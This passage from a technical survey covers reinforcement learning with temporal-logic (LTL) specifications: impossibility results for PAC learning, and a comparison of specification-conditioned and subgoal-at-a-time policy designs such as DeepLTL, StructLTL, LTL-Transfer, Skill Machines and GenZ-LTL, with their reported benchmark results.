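The agent also can't do well in both environments by randomizing. Every run ends in h or q, and an action that leads to h in one environment leads to q in the other, so any policy's success probabilities in the two environments add up to 1. An agent that picks actions at random succeeds half the time in each, which is far below the best possible.

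With a deadline or discounting, the agent still doesn't know which action is right, but choosing the wrong one hardly affects its score. If the agent must reach h within 100 steps, even the right action succeeds with a probability of only about 0.0001, so the wrong action is at most that much worse and every policy is nearly optimal. With a discount factor of γ = 0.94, the best possible return is below 0.00002.

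Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that isn't finitary. Each such formula has a trace that repeats some loop forever, and after any number of repetitions, a different continuation would reverse the verdict. For G ¬d, the trace is an endless series of empty steps, and a broken decoration can reverse the verdict at any point. They label the states of the two environments to match this pattern, so that the formula poses the same problem as F h. The theorem holds even if the learner can sample any action in any state without first having to reach that state.

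They also ran existing algorithms on the two environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. For each p, the chance of learning a nearly optimal policy rose from 0 towards 1 as the number of samples grew, but the number needed for a 90 per cent chance rose steeply as p fell. Someone who doesn't know p therefore cannot tell when to stop training.

Alur and colleagues independently proved a narrower result, that no PAC algorithm exists for safety formulas. They attribute this to a lack of robustness. For example, a robot that stays next to a vase satisfies G ¬d with probability 1 if it never slips. If it slips onto the vase once in a million steps on average, it is certain to break it eventually, so the probability is 0. An error of one in a million in the agent's model can therefore turn the best policy into the worst one. Such a small change in the probabilities barely affects discounted returns.

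This mismatch also limits the translations into rewards. Suppose a step-by-step translation turns safety formulas into discounted rewards without using the transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues prove that for any such translation, there is an environment where a policy can earn nearly the highest return without having nearly the highest chance of satisfying the formula. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so a translation that is correct in theory may still give a poor policy in practice.

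### Ways round the theorem

One response is to let the guarantee depend on another parameter. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) adds the ε-recurrence time T. Under a fixed policy, every run in a finite environment eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. For that policy, T is the number of steps after which the run has visited every state in such a set twice, with probability at least 1 − ε. The environment's T is the largest value over all policies. The first T steps of a run are therefore usually enough to tell how it will behave forever.

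Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from samples. Until the agent has tried an action often enough in a given state, the algorithm treats that action as leading straight to success, which encourages the agent to try it. The number of steps the agent spends with a poor policy grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. This bound is polynomial, so the guarantee holds again.

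In the two environments above, however, T is about 3 million steps when p = 0.000001 and ε = 0.05. The extra parameter measures the difficulty that Yang and colleagues found but does not remove it, and the designer has to know T or an upper bound on it. The designer can calculate a bound from the smallest transition probability, but it can be far above T. In Perez and colleagues' grid-world example with 12 product states, T is 19, while their formula based on the smallest probability (0.2) gives about 22 billion.

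The guarantee requires a very large number of samples even when T is known. For the same grid world, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the algorithm needs about 71 million samples of an action in a state before it can use its estimate. The policy is then guaranteed to be within 6ε, or 0.3, of the best. The program took about 40 minutes, and Perez and colleagues never saw it return a suboptimal policy, so the required number of samples is probably much too high.

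A learner can also report the accuracy it has achieved instead of fixing it in advance. Yang and colleagues cite one such algorithm for guarantee formulas. It runs for a set time, then returns a policy and the ε it has achieved. In a bad case this ε is 1, which gives no information about the policy.

The other main reply changes the objective. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, prove that a PAC guarantee exists whenever the objective is uniformly continuous. Uniform continuity means that for any tolerance there is a number of steps H such that two runs with the same first H steps have scores within that tolerance of each other. If a program can also compute the score to any desired accuracy, it can compute H, and the agent can learn with a finite amount of computation.

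Discounted reward machines meet this condition. If rewards are at most 1 and γ is 0.9, rewards after the first 66 steps can change the return by no more than 0.01. At γ = 0.998, the same precision takes about 5,400 steps. An LTL formula scores each trace as 0 or 1, so its score is continuous only if the formula is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps always decides it. Bozkurt and colleagues' objective with two fixed discount factors is also learnable, but it differs from the formula, and the best policy for it may be the quitter.

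The 2023 result is about what is possible in principle. Its proof treats every history of up to H steps as a separate state, and the number of histories grows exponentially with H. The paper's definition of learnability also omits the usual requirement that the number of samples be polynomial.

For the coffee errand, the simplest solution is a deadline. Delivery within 75 steps, the time limit in Vaezipoor and colleagues' grid world, is finitary. If the agent gets an undiscounted reward of 1 for delivering in time and 0 otherwise, its expected return equals its success rate. The policy needs the remaining time as an input, because a risky short cut may be the best choice with six steps left but a bad choice with sixty. A designer can also put a deadline on a patrol, for example by requiring a visit to A in every block of 50 steps for the next 1,000. Even so, a PAC guarantee for such a task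 covers only the formula and environment the agent trained on. An unseen formula needs new training before the guarantee applies, unless a single policy can take the formula as an input.

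## Policies that read the whole specification

A policy that takes the specification as an input can in principle carry out a formula that did not appear in training. At the start of each training episode, software draws a new specification φ from a distribution over a large set and computes the episode's rewards from it. The policy π(a | s, φ) gives the probability of each action a given the environment state s and the specification. The aim is a high average probability of success over the whole distribution, including the many specifications never drawn in training.

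The policy's second input must now be a description of the remaining task that keeps the same meaning across specifications. The machine state no longer works for this, because u₁ may stand for "coffee fetched" in one task's machine and "mail fetched" in another's.

Researchers have tried at least five such descriptions since 2020. The table shows each one for the coffee errand, (¬d) U (c ∧ ((¬d) U o)), before the robot gets the coffee. The descriptions are ordered by how much of the reasoning is done in software, from least to most, so those further down leave less for the network to learn.

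| Description | The coffee errand | What the network must learn, besides how to move |
|---|---|---|
| A network wired like the formula | Nine sub-networks of six kinds | What the operators mean, and how much of the task is done |
| The remaining formula, as a tree | Nine nodes, falling to four after the coffee | What the operators mean |
| The automaton, as a graph | Four states and their transitions | Which path to take through the automaton |
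| A list of subgoals, as sets of true propositions | Reach {coffee}, avoid {decoration}; then reach {office}, avoid {decoration} | What each set means, and how one subgoal affects the next |
| A list of subgoals, as short Boolean formulas | Reach "coffee", avoid "decoration"; then reach "office", avoid "decoration" | What each proposition means, how propositions combine, and how one subgoal affects the next |

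### Networks wired like the formula

Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2020), in *Encoding formulas as deep networks*, give every operator and every proposition its own small recurrent network and connect these networks along the formula's parse tree. For the errand, the model has two copies each of the networks for U, ¬ and d, and one each for ∧, c and o. Copies of the same network share weights, so what the "until" network learns applies wherever that operator occurs. At each step, every network receives features of the robot's surroundings and exchanges information with its neighbours in the tree, and the network at the top produces the action.

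The agent never receives the formula's automaton, so it has to infer the meaning of "until" from rewards alone. It gets a small reward for steps that the automaton allows, 1 for reaching an accepting state and −1 for a violation.

The choice of training formulas mattered a lot. Kuo and colleagues found that a single sequence of actions often satisfied most randomly generated formulas, so an agent could have scored well without using its input. In a purely symbolic domain, where the agent only has to output a 15-step sequence that satisfies the formula, they therefore rejected every formula satisfied by more than 0.0001 per cent of sequences. They also rejected formulas that overlapped too much with the previous one.

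In a crafting world on a 7 × 7 grid, the agents succeeded on 59 per cent of held-out formulas after training on 1,000 formulas, and on 70 per cent after training on 4,000 (the paper's results table gives 67 per cent). An agent that never received the formula succeeded on 48 per cent, so much of the score does not depend on the specification at all. The symbolic domain gives clearer evidence:

| Share of formulas satisfied | Symbolic, new formulas | Symbolic, about twice as long | Crafting, new formulas | Crafting, about twice as long |
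|---|---|---|---|---|
| No formula as input | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Formula compressed into one vector | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Network wired like the formula | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Success on new symbolic formulas rose from 65 per cent with 1,000 training formulas to 90 per cent with 10,000. Kuo and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve to such results and predicted nearly perfect performance at about 24,000. The extrapolation is risky because a logarithmic curve keeps rising past 100 per cent, so it must stop fitting the results somewhere near the predicted point.

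### The remaining formula as part of the state

In Kuo and colleagues' design, the formula stays the same throughout a run, so the recurrent networks must keep track of which parts the agent has completed. Vaezipoor and colleagues progress the formula after every step, so their design doesn't need this tracking.

Each state of the MDP is a pair ⟨s, φ⟩ of an environment state and a remaining formula. Each run starts with a randomly drawn environment state and formula. When the agent takes an action, the environment moves to s′ with its usual probability, and software replaces φ with its progression. The run ends with a reward of +1 if the formula becomes true or −1 if it becomes false. The possible formulas are those in the training distribution and everything that progression can turn them into.

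In the office, moving left from (4, 6) to the coffee machine changes the pair of position and remaining task from ⟨(4, 6), T⟩ to ⟨(3, 6), R⟩, where T is the whole errand and R is (¬d) U o. The errand "mail, then office" also leaves R once the mail is collected, so experience from either errand helps train the policy on the other.

This MDP has far too many states for a table, so a graph neural network turns the formula into a vector. Each node of the syntax tree starts with a vector that encodes its operator or proposition. In each of eight rounds, every node combines its own vector with those of its children, using different weights for a left child, a right child and the only child of an operator such as ¬. The policy then receives the root's vector and the encoded observation.

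Eight rounds carry information up at most eight edges. In a chain like the errand, each additional stop is two edges deeper in the tree, so with six stops the root receives nothing about the last two. The policy therefore sees only the beginning of a long specification, but progression brings later stops into range as the agent completes earlier ones.

Vaezipoor and colleagues also pretrain the graph network without any physical environment. Each action makes one proposition true, and the agent must progress the formula to "true" in as few steps as possible. Learning in the real environment then starts from the pretrained network. Pretraining made learning faster but had only a small effect on final results.

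The main tests use a 7 × 7 grid on which each of 12 letters appears twice. In the avoidance tasks, the agent must reach letters in order while avoiding others, and the forbidden letters change as it makes progress. Training tasks had one or two parallel chains of up to three stops. The table gives the average total reward.

| Agent | Training distribution | One chain of six stops | Three chains of two stops |
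|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network with progression, pretrained | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Graph network with progression | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Recurrent network with progression | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Recurrent network without progression | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.35 |
| Only the effect of each proposition on the formula | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

The gap between 0.98 and 0.32 on the training distribution comes from two changes, adding progression and replacing the recurrent network with a graph network. Progression accounts for most of the gap, since adding it to the recurrent network raises the reward from 0.32 to 0.89. The graph network matters more on longer chains, where it scores 0.98 and the recurrent network with progression scores only 0.42.

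Three chains can forbid three letters at once, one more than the agent ever faced in training, which may explain the fall to 0.57. The number of stops does not explain it, because both kinds of new task have six in total, as do the largest training tasks. An average of 0.57 means that the agent succeeded in between 57 and 78.5 per cent of runs, depending on how many of the others ended in violations rather than time-outs. The agent in the last row is told only whether each proposition would advance the task, break it or leave it unchanged, yet it does equally well on three chains, so reading the whole formula gave no measurable advantage in the case furthest from training.

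Tasks that only specify an order cannot be violated, so their average reward equals the success rate. The networks were trained on chains of at most five stops. On chains of 15, the graph network with progression succeeded 97% of the time, the recurrent network with progression 29%, and the recurrent network without progression 3%.

### Pretrained automaton embeddings

An automaton lists the effect of every event, so the network doesn't have to learn what "until" does, as it would from a syntax tree. In *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2024) give the policy a vector computed from a set of finite automata, all of which must accept. Their method is called RAD-embeddings, after the "reach-avoid derived" automata they train the encoder on.

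Keeping the automata separate saves a lot of space. Three parallel chains of two steps need 27 states in a single automaton, but only nine as three automata of three states. A graph network with attention, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, passes information backwards along the transitions to each automaton's current state and from there to a shared "and" node. After every step of the run, software updates the current states and merges any that have become equivalent, which does the same job as progression.

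Automata, like formulas, have no natural distribution to sample from. Yalcinkaya and colleagues observe that any path through an automaton is a series of reach-avoid subgoals, each of which requires making one event happen while avoiding the events that lead elsewhere. Their generator builds a random chain of such subgoals, redirects some transitions at random to add shortcuts and setbacks, and simplifies the result. As in Vaezipoor and colleagues' scheme, the encoder first trains in an artificial environment where the agent picks events directly.

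On the letter grid, policies with a frozen pretrained encoder satisfied more than 95 per cent of sampled tasks, while policies without pretraining barely learned the tasks. Freezing the encoder gave better results than continuing to train it and cut training time by about 20 per cent.

In one test, the policy trained only on sets of up to five single-step tasks but satisfied about 90 per cent of tasks from the full distribution, including tasks with several stages. The encoder had already processed such tasks in pretraining, so they were new only to the rest of the agent. The result suggests that an agent can learn the logic of tasks separately from movement and then combine the two.

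In a continuous world of coloured zones, the policies handled up to ten automata at once if each task was short, but did worse on tasks of five or more steps. Yalcinkaya and colleagues suspect the agents ran out of time, since the failed runs were long.

They also examined which tasks receive similar vectors. An older graph network without attention failed to separate tasks in which a forbidden event means permanent failure from tasks in which the agent can recover, even though their automata differ clearly. The network with attention separated them. A policy that receives nearly the same vector for both kinds of task has little basis for being more careful when failure is permanent.

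### Lists of subgoals

A network that receives a whole automaton must still work out which path to take through it. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) uses a search algorithm for this instead. It translates the formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and lists every path from the current automaton state to a cycle that contains an accepting state. Each path becomes a list of reach-avoid subgoals. The reach set for a transition contains every combination of true propositions that triggers it, and the avoid set contains the combinations that lead to some other state.

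For "fetch coffee or mail, then go to the office", the search finds two lists, one through the coffee machine and one through the mail. The agent's value function estimates the expected return for each list from the robot's present position, and the agent follows the list with the higher estimate. It chooses again whenever the automaton state changes. Because the search works on cycles, the method also handles endless tasks such as patrolling, which progression with rewards of +1 and −1 cannot.

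The value function trains on discounted rewards, so the bias towards short, risky routes can affect the choice of list as well as the movements.

The agent trains on randomly generated lists of subgoals, one per run, rather than on formulas. It receives a reward of 1 for completing the list and −1 for reaching anything in the current avoid set. On the letter grid, training starts with single subgoals, moves on when the agent succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and ends with lists of three.

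This changes what counts as an unseen task, because a formula may be entirely new while every list the search extracts from it is short and of a familiar kind. One test formula contained 11 different letters and had an automaton of 656 states, yet the agents satisfied it in 98 per cent of runs. They succeeded in 82 per cent of runs on a much simpler formula, which required the agent to avoid five letters until it reached a sixth and then go to a seventh. The size of a specification is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty, which Jackermeier and Abate conclude depends mainly on the environment.

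Success still depends heavily on the neural network. The standard version encodes each set of propositions as a vector and feeds these vectors, last subgoal first, into a recurrent network. When Jackermeier and Abate replaced this network with a small Transformer and kept the specifications and search the same, the success rate fell on all six test formulas in the coloured-zone world, in one case from 91 to 46 per cent.

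In the other experiment, they increased the number of coloured regions from 8 to 20. Average success generally fell, and differences between training seeds grew. They attribute this to some seeds producing a policy that never learns to reach a particular region reliably and so fails every task that includes it. A designer can easily trace this kind of failure because the structure of the specification allows each proposition to be tested separately before relying on any combination.

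### From automaton to Boolean formulas

DeepLTL learns a separate vector for every combination of true propositions. This works when only one proposition is true at a time, but ten independent propositions have 1,024 combinations, and what the agent learns about individual propositions does not carry over to their combinations. In StructLTL, first released in February 2026, Jackermeier and colleagues keep the search for paths but replace the sets with short Boolean formulas.

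Their warehouse environment has a robot that can carry a crate, a vase or both, and three places, which are region A, region B and a door. If the places do not overlap, there are 4 × 4 = 16 possible combinations of load and location. Take the following task, an extended version of one of their test formulas:

¬(A ∨ door) U (vase ∧ B ∧ F door)

The robot must bring a vase to region B without entering region A or the door area, and afterwards go to the door. The automaton has one path to success, with two steps:

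| Step | Combinations to reach | As a formula | Combinations to avoid | As a formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2: in B with a vase, with or without a crate | vase ∧ B | 8: in A or at the door, with any load | A ∨ door |
| 2 | 4: at the door, with any load | door | None | – |

The Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard method for simplifying digital circuits, finds the shortest formula that is true for the listed combinations and false for all others. Each formula consists of alternatives joined by "or", and each alternative consists of propositions or their negations joined by "and".

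The encoder follows this form. Each proposition has a learned vector e, and a learned linear layer transforms the vector if the proposition is negated. The encoder adds up the vectors within each alternative and applies a learned function f∧, then adds up the alternatives and applies another learned function f∨. For the first step this gives

- reach: f∨( f∧( e_vase + e_B ) )
- avoid: f∨( f∧( e_A ) + f∧( e_door ) )

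An unseen combination such as "crate ∧ vase ∧ door" is therefore encoded entirely from vectors seen in training. This makes generalisation possible but does not guarantee it, because f∧ never received the sum of these particular vectors in training.

The encoder then joins each step's reach and avoid vectors into one vector, z₁ for the first step and z₂ for the second. An attention mechanism compares z₁ with the vector of every step in the list, computes a weighted average of the steps, and adds a transformed version of that average to z₁. The policy receives the result along with the encoded observation. The vector for "bring a vase to B" now also contains some information about the door, which can influence how the robot approaches B.

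Before computing the weights, the mechanism subtracts a constant m times the distance from the score of each later step. In the coloured-zone world, m is 0.5, so with equal scores the second step gets about 61 per cent of the weight of the first. In the warehouse, m is 5 and the second step gets less than 1 per cent, so later steps have little influence on the policy unless the learned scores offset the penalty.

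Preparation takes little time for specifications of the size tested, though its worst case is still double-exponential. In the warehouse, building the automaton took around 0.4 seconds and simplifying the formulas took at most 13 milliseconds, and each step is done once per task.

Jackermeier and colleagues tested the encoder by replacing it with two more general ones in the warehouse, with 10 seeds each. A recurrent network that processed the Boolean formulas symbol by symbol had some success at first but failed to learn useful encodings as the formulas became more complex. A graph network over the syntax tree learned quickly and then became unstable. Vaezipoor and colleagues had found that a graph network encoded whole LTL formulas best, but theirs used different weights for different kinds of edge, and progression kept simplifying its input. The two results are compatible and suggest that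 an encoder that works well for one description of a task may work poorly for another.

The researchers tested the attention mechanism in a version of the coloured-zone world where all green zones disappear once the agent enters a purple one. A policy that received only the current step learned fastest but stopped improving early. A policy with a recurrent network instead of attention achieved better final results, and the policy with attention achieved the best. Looking ahead is unusually valuable in this environment, and the researchers did not repeat the comparison in the warehouse, where the large penalty makes attention much less useful.

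## Policies that pursue one subgoal at a time

A policy that reads the whole specification can receive input unlike anything in its training, such as a deeper formula or a longer list of subgoals. Another design gives the policy only the next reach-avoid subgoal, while software tracks the automaton's state. For the coffee errand, the policy first receives "reach coffee, avoid decorations". Once the robot has the coffee, the input changes to "reach the office, avoid decorations".

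With a policy that pursues one subgoal at a time, an unseen task with twelve stops becomes twelve short tasks of a familiar kind. Suppose a world has regions of four colours that never overlap. Each subgoal is to reach one colour while avoiding any selection of the other three, so there are 4 × 2³ = 32 subgoals, and training can cover them all. A policy that instead receives lists of four subgoals could face up to 32⁴, or about a million, different lists and must generalise to most of them. Even when training covers every subgoal, the robot may start one from a place or at a speed that was rare in training.

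### Single tasks and unseen objects

*Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (León, Shanahan and Belardinelli, 2020) divides the agent into a symbolic module and a neural network. The symbolic module computes every sequence of basic tasks that would satisfy the instruction, then passes the network one task at a time. A basic task is to get a named object, something other than that object, or either of two objects. If one sequence starts with wood and another with iron, the network receives "wood or iron". If the agent then picks up wood, the module drops the iron sequence and sends the next task in the wood sequence.

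The network trains only on basic tasks. In the first test world, a crafting grid, each instruction shows a picture of the object, and the tests use objects that were absent from training. In the second world, the network has to learn which word stands for which object, so it trains on "get this object" for every object. In that world's tests, only the "something else" and "either of two" instructions use objects that did not appear in that kind of instruction during training.

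An agent can earn a high reward without following such instructions if it is good at moving from object to object. León and colleagues therefore built maps with one object worth +1 and another worth −1. A reliable instruction points to the +1 object and a deceptive one to the −1 object, so an agent that follows instructions should do well with reliable ones and badly with deceptive ones. The table gives average rewards in the crafting grid after training with 20 objects, scaled so that a random walker scores 1.

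| Network | Instruction | Reliable | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network for Atari games | Get this object | 4.14 | 4.16 |
| Standard network for Atari games | Get something else | 3.94 | 3.97 |
| Network matched to the grid | Get this object | 5.43 | 0.11 |
| Network matched to the grid | Get something else | 4.40 | 0.14 |

The Atari network evidently did not use the instructions. The other network, whose image-processing layers divide the picture exactly along the grid's cells, followed negated instructions even after training with six objects. It scored 2.20 with reliable instructions and 0.44 with deceptive ones, though results varied a lot over five training runs.

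On long instructions about unseen objects, the matched network averaged 7.45 after training with 20 objects but 3.08 after training with six. The Atari network averaged 2.99 with 20 objects and 2.45 with six. The symbolic module handles the length of the instruction, but the network still has to interpret each step, and how well it did so depended on its architecture and how varied its training was.

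### Reusing a skill only where it is safe

Liu, Shah and colleagues, in *LTL-Transfer*, reuse policies from earlier tasks and check beforehand whether each one fits. Their agent first learns 50 LTL tasks, with a separate policy for each reward-machine state. Software turns these policies into skills and records three facts about each skill:

- the condition that holds while the skill runs;
- the condition that ends it;
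- the probability, from each starting cell, that it ends in this way.

The software estimates the probabilities by running the policy repeatedly from every cell.

For a new task, the software builds the reward machine and looks for skills that match its transitions. Under the strict rule, everything that can happen while the skill runs must keep the machine in its current state, and everything that can end the skill must trigger the desired transition. The relaxed rule requires only some overlap between the conditions but still rejects any skill that could cause permanent failure. Suppose a robot learned to fetch coffee in a task that did not mention decorations. That skill may take the robot across a decoration, so both rules reject the skill for the coffee errand.

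The agent runs the matching skill with the highest chance of success. If the machine state doesn't change, the agent discards that skill and tries the next. If no skills remain, it stops and reports failure.

After training on 50 tasks in a crafting world of 19 × 19 cells, the agent completed over 90 per cent of 100 difficult unseen tasks and all 300 simpler ones. It never violated a specification. It succeeded significantly more often under the relaxed rule than under the strict one. When the probability of a move slipping rose from 0 to 0.4, success fell by only about 3 per cent.

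Trained on the same 50 tasks, LTL2Action violated specifications about as often as a random policy. This comparison puts LTL2Action at a disadvantage because Vaezipoor and colleagues designed it to train on a new formula in every run.

LTL-Transfer makes failures more predictable, since an agent without a suitable skill stops before it breaks anything. But its estimates of success apply to the cells of a particular map, and Liu and colleagues define the problem as solving new tasks in the same environment. They used the method to plan routes for a four-legged robot in an indoor space of 31 cells. They transferred skills learned from 20 training tasks to 100 new tasks and ran 50 of these on the robot.

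### Combining value functions

LTL-Transfer cannot modify the unsafe coffee skill, so it has to reject it. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2024) builds the missing skill by combining value functions the agent has already learned.

For each proposition p, the agent learns a value Q_p(s, g, a). This is the value of action a in state s if the agent intends to stop in situation g, where g lists the propositions that are true there. Stopping earns 1 if p is true and 0 otherwise. The values combine as follows:

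- A or B: max(Q_A, Q_B)
- A and B: min(Q_A, Q_B)
- not A: (Q_max + Q_min) − Q_A

Q_max is the value when every stopping situation earns the highest reward, and Q_min is the value when every one earns the lowest. Suppose an office has two coffee machines, and the nearer one is in the same cell as a decoration. The table gives invented values for the best action towards each machine.

| Value | Nearer machine, with decoration | Farther machine, without |
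|---|---|---|
| Q for coffee | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Q for decoration | 0.9 | 0 |
| Q_max | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Q_min | 0 | 0 |
| Not decoration | 0.9 + 0 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.8 + 0 − 0 = 0.8 |
| Coffee and not decoration | min(0.9, 0) = 0 | min(0.8, 0.8) = 0.8 |

The robot goes to the farther machine without more training. An ordinary value function for coffee would store only the best value, 0.9, so the robot could not recover the second option from it.

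This calculation accounts for where the robot stops but not what it crosses on the way. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore add a record of which propositions have changed since the skill began, and the agent learns a value function for each possible entry in the record. The formula can then include "no decoration on the way" like any other condition. For the office's eight propositions, the agent needs 16 value functions, although 2²⁵⁶ Boolean conditions are possible. However, the record can take 2⁸ = 256 values, and each value function must cover every combination of record and environment state.

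A skill machine is a reward machine with one of these combined skills attached to each state. Planning on the reward machine determines which skill each state gets.

### GenZ-LTL

A single neural policy can also learn all the subgoals. GCRL-LTL (Qiu, Mao and Zhu, 2023) trains a policy to reach individual goals and uses a heuristic to choose a sequence of them. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) argues that GCRL-LTL has limited ability to enforce safety constraints because its training doesn't model them explicitly. The paper proposes GenZ-LTL, which treats avoidance as a separate constraint.

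**Extracting subgoals.** GenZ-LTL searches the formula's Büchi automaton for paths to success, much as DeepLTL does. It creates a separate subgoal for each set of true propositions that moves the automaton along such a path. Each subgoal also includes every set to avoid because it would move the automaton off all the paths. For example, the task "fetch coffee or mail, then go to the office, without touching a decoration" starts with two candidate subgoals, "reach coffee, avoid decorations" and "reach mail, avoid decorations".

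GenZ-LTL trains the agent on one random subgoal at a time, without a curriculum. When the agent completes a subgoal, it receives another random one, and the run continues until the agent violates a subgoal or time runs out.

**Merging sensor readings.** Within a single subgoal, a region's colour matters only because it determines whether the agent should reach, avoid or ignore that region. In the coloured-zone world, the robot has a separate lidar reading for each colour, which gives the distance to the nearest region of that colour along each beam. Suppose the subgoal is to reach magenta and avoid blue and green. If three beams measure distances of 4, 1 and 6 to blue and 2, 5 and 6 to green, the merged "avoid" reading takes the smaller distance on each beam, giving 2, 1 and 6. The "reach" reading is the one for magenta. In the letter grid, each cell becomes "reach", "avoid" or "neutral".

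The policy then needs no description of the subgoal, because the merged readings already contain it. It can also handle colours that were absent from training. On tasks with three reach-avoid subgoals in a row, the success rate was 0.96 with four colours and 0.93 with ten, and the violation rate was 0.02 in both cases.

The merging depends on several assumptions about the sensors:

- The observation separates into a part that has nothing to do with propositions, such as the robot's speed, and a part that does.
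- The second part separates further into one reading for each set of propositions.
- All these readings come from the same kind of sensor, apart from a known transformation such as a rotation.
- Each number in a reading changes in a consistent direction, so that an operation such as taking the minimum keeps the information that matters.

Someone must also choose the merging operation for each kind of sensor. These assumptions suit a robot with one lidar reading per colour, but they fail in the warehouse of Jackermeier and colleagues, where some propositions concern what the robot is carrying and others its location.

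**Avoidance as a hard constraint.** Many agents trade violations off against successes, because both count towards one discounted total. GenZ-LTL separates the two. The agent gets a reward of 1 for completing the subgoal, and a safety signal h that is 1 in a forbidden state and −1 elsewhere. The reachability value is the highest value of h from the present state s onwards:

V_h(s) = max h(s_t) over all later steps t, including the present one

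A run has a value of 1 if it contains a violation, whenever it occurs, and −1 otherwise. The policy must keep V_h at or below 0 in every state where some policy can do so, and maximise its reward within that limit. In states where a violation is inevitable, it minimises V_h instead.

The software starts without a classification of the states, so another network learns a safety weight λ for each one. The objective therefore imposes a hard constraint, but the trained policy satisfies it only approximately. Chance weakens the constraint further because the learned V_h is an average over runs. A route with a 40 per cent risk of breaking a vase has a value of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which still meets the condition. In tests with a simulated four-legged robot, the violation rate reached 0.09 on one specification.

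If there are several candidate subgoals, the agent picks the one with the highest V_r − λV_h, where V_r is the expected discounted reward. For example, if λ is 0.5 and coffee has a V_r of 0.8 but lies behind a row of vases, so that its V_h is 0.4, then coffee scores 0.6. Mail has a V_r of 0.7 and a V_h of −0.8, so it scores 1.1 and the agent goes for it first.

Some subgoals are impossible, and the agent may not know this beforehand. Guo and colleagues give the example ¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta) in a world where blue and green never overlap. They placed the blue and green regions closer to the agent than magenta, so it usually tried the impossible subgoal first. GenZ-LTL sets a time limit slightly above the longest time any subgoal took at the end of training. After that, the agent marks the subgoal as impossible and switches to the next best subgoal. Switching is safe if the agent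 has respected the avoid set during the failed attempt. In the experiment, GenZ-LTL switched to magenta, while the earlier methods got stuck.

Guo and colleagues tested versions of their method with parts removed, using tasks with a single reach-avoid subgoal and a forbidden region directly between the agent and its target. The version with the safety constraint but without merged readings was safer than DeepLTL, and adding merged readings improved performance further.

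Jackermeier and colleagues measured the effect of merging in their own version of the coloured-zone world. On the five finite tasks that need little planning ahead, the average success rate was 0.96 with merging and 0.91 without. Efficiency differed more, with successful runs averaging about 140 steps with merging and 204 without. In the warehouse, where merging is impossible, the success rate ranged from 0.06 to 0.99 depending on the task.

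### The cost of not looking ahead

A policy that receives one subgoal at a time is myopic because it cannot account for the subgoals that follow. The sub-policies in HRM have the same weakness, and the result there is a longer route. In other environments it can make the task impossible, as in Jackermeier and colleagues' example of a room that locks once the agent enters it.

Suppose an office building has two such rooms, each with a coffee machine, and the robot must fetch coffee and then deliver it to a desk, which is placed in one of the two rooms at random for each run. The coffee machines are 4 and 6 moves away, and γ is 0.9. For the subgoal "reach coffee", the nearer machine has a value of 0.9³ = 0.73 and the farther one 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so the myopic robot always enters the nearer room. It succeeds only when the desk is there, which is half the time. A policy that also receives the second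 subgoal can choose the room with the desk and succeed every time.

More training cannot help the myopic robot, because it already carries out each subgoal as well as possible. Switching subgoals doesn't help either, because the door has locked by the time the robot needs the desk. Its success rate depends entirely on the building's layout, and would be zero if the desk were always in the farther room.

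Jackermeier and colleagues tested this problem in 2026 in their version of the coloured-zone world, where entering a purple zone removes all the green ones. If a task requires both colours, the agent must visit green first, but the formula doesn't specify this order. The table includes a simple prediction, which assumes that the agent is equally likely to pick any colour that would advance the task at that point.

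| Task | Predicted success | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, then yellow with no red in between; also purple | 1/2 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Green before any yellow; also one of yellow, purple or red | 2/3 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| All four colours in any order | 1/2 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Purple and green in any order | 1/2 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Purple or red, then green | 1/2 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
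| Yellow with no red before it, then green; also purple | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Red, then yellow, then green with no red after yellow; also purple | 1/8 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.81 |

In the last task, for example, the agent has three chances to go to purple too early. If it chose at random each time, it would avoid all three with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, or about 0.13. The prediction is within 0.02 of GenZ-LTL's result on every task, so the agent behaves as if it chose the order at random. The main cause is not the merging of sensor readings, which hides purple zones when the current subgoal doesn't involve them. Without merging, GenZ-LTL still reached only 0.52, 0.59 and 0.50 on the first three tasks.

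StructLTL and DeepLTL do better because their policies also receive the later subgoals. But both were trained on lists of at most two subgoals, and their success rates are lowest on the last two tasks, which need longer lists. Giving a policy later subgoals therefore brings back some of the unfamiliar input that single subgoals remove. It also helps little when subgoals don't interfere with one another. On the five tasks that need little planning ahead, GenZ-LTL's success rate was about the same as StructLTL's, and its successful runs were shorter, averaging about 140 steps against 163. Guo and colleagues also found that GenZ-LTL outperformed DeepLTL when the agent could observe only half of the environment, a setting in which later goals are often out of view.

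A designer who knows about the disappearing zones can encode this in the formula by replacing F purple ∧ F green with (¬purple U green) ∧ F purple. The automaton then keeps purple in the avoid set until the agent has reached green, which gives a myopic policy the information it needs. But the designer has to know about the interaction beforehand and include it in every task that involves both colours.

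### When solving the parts solves the whole

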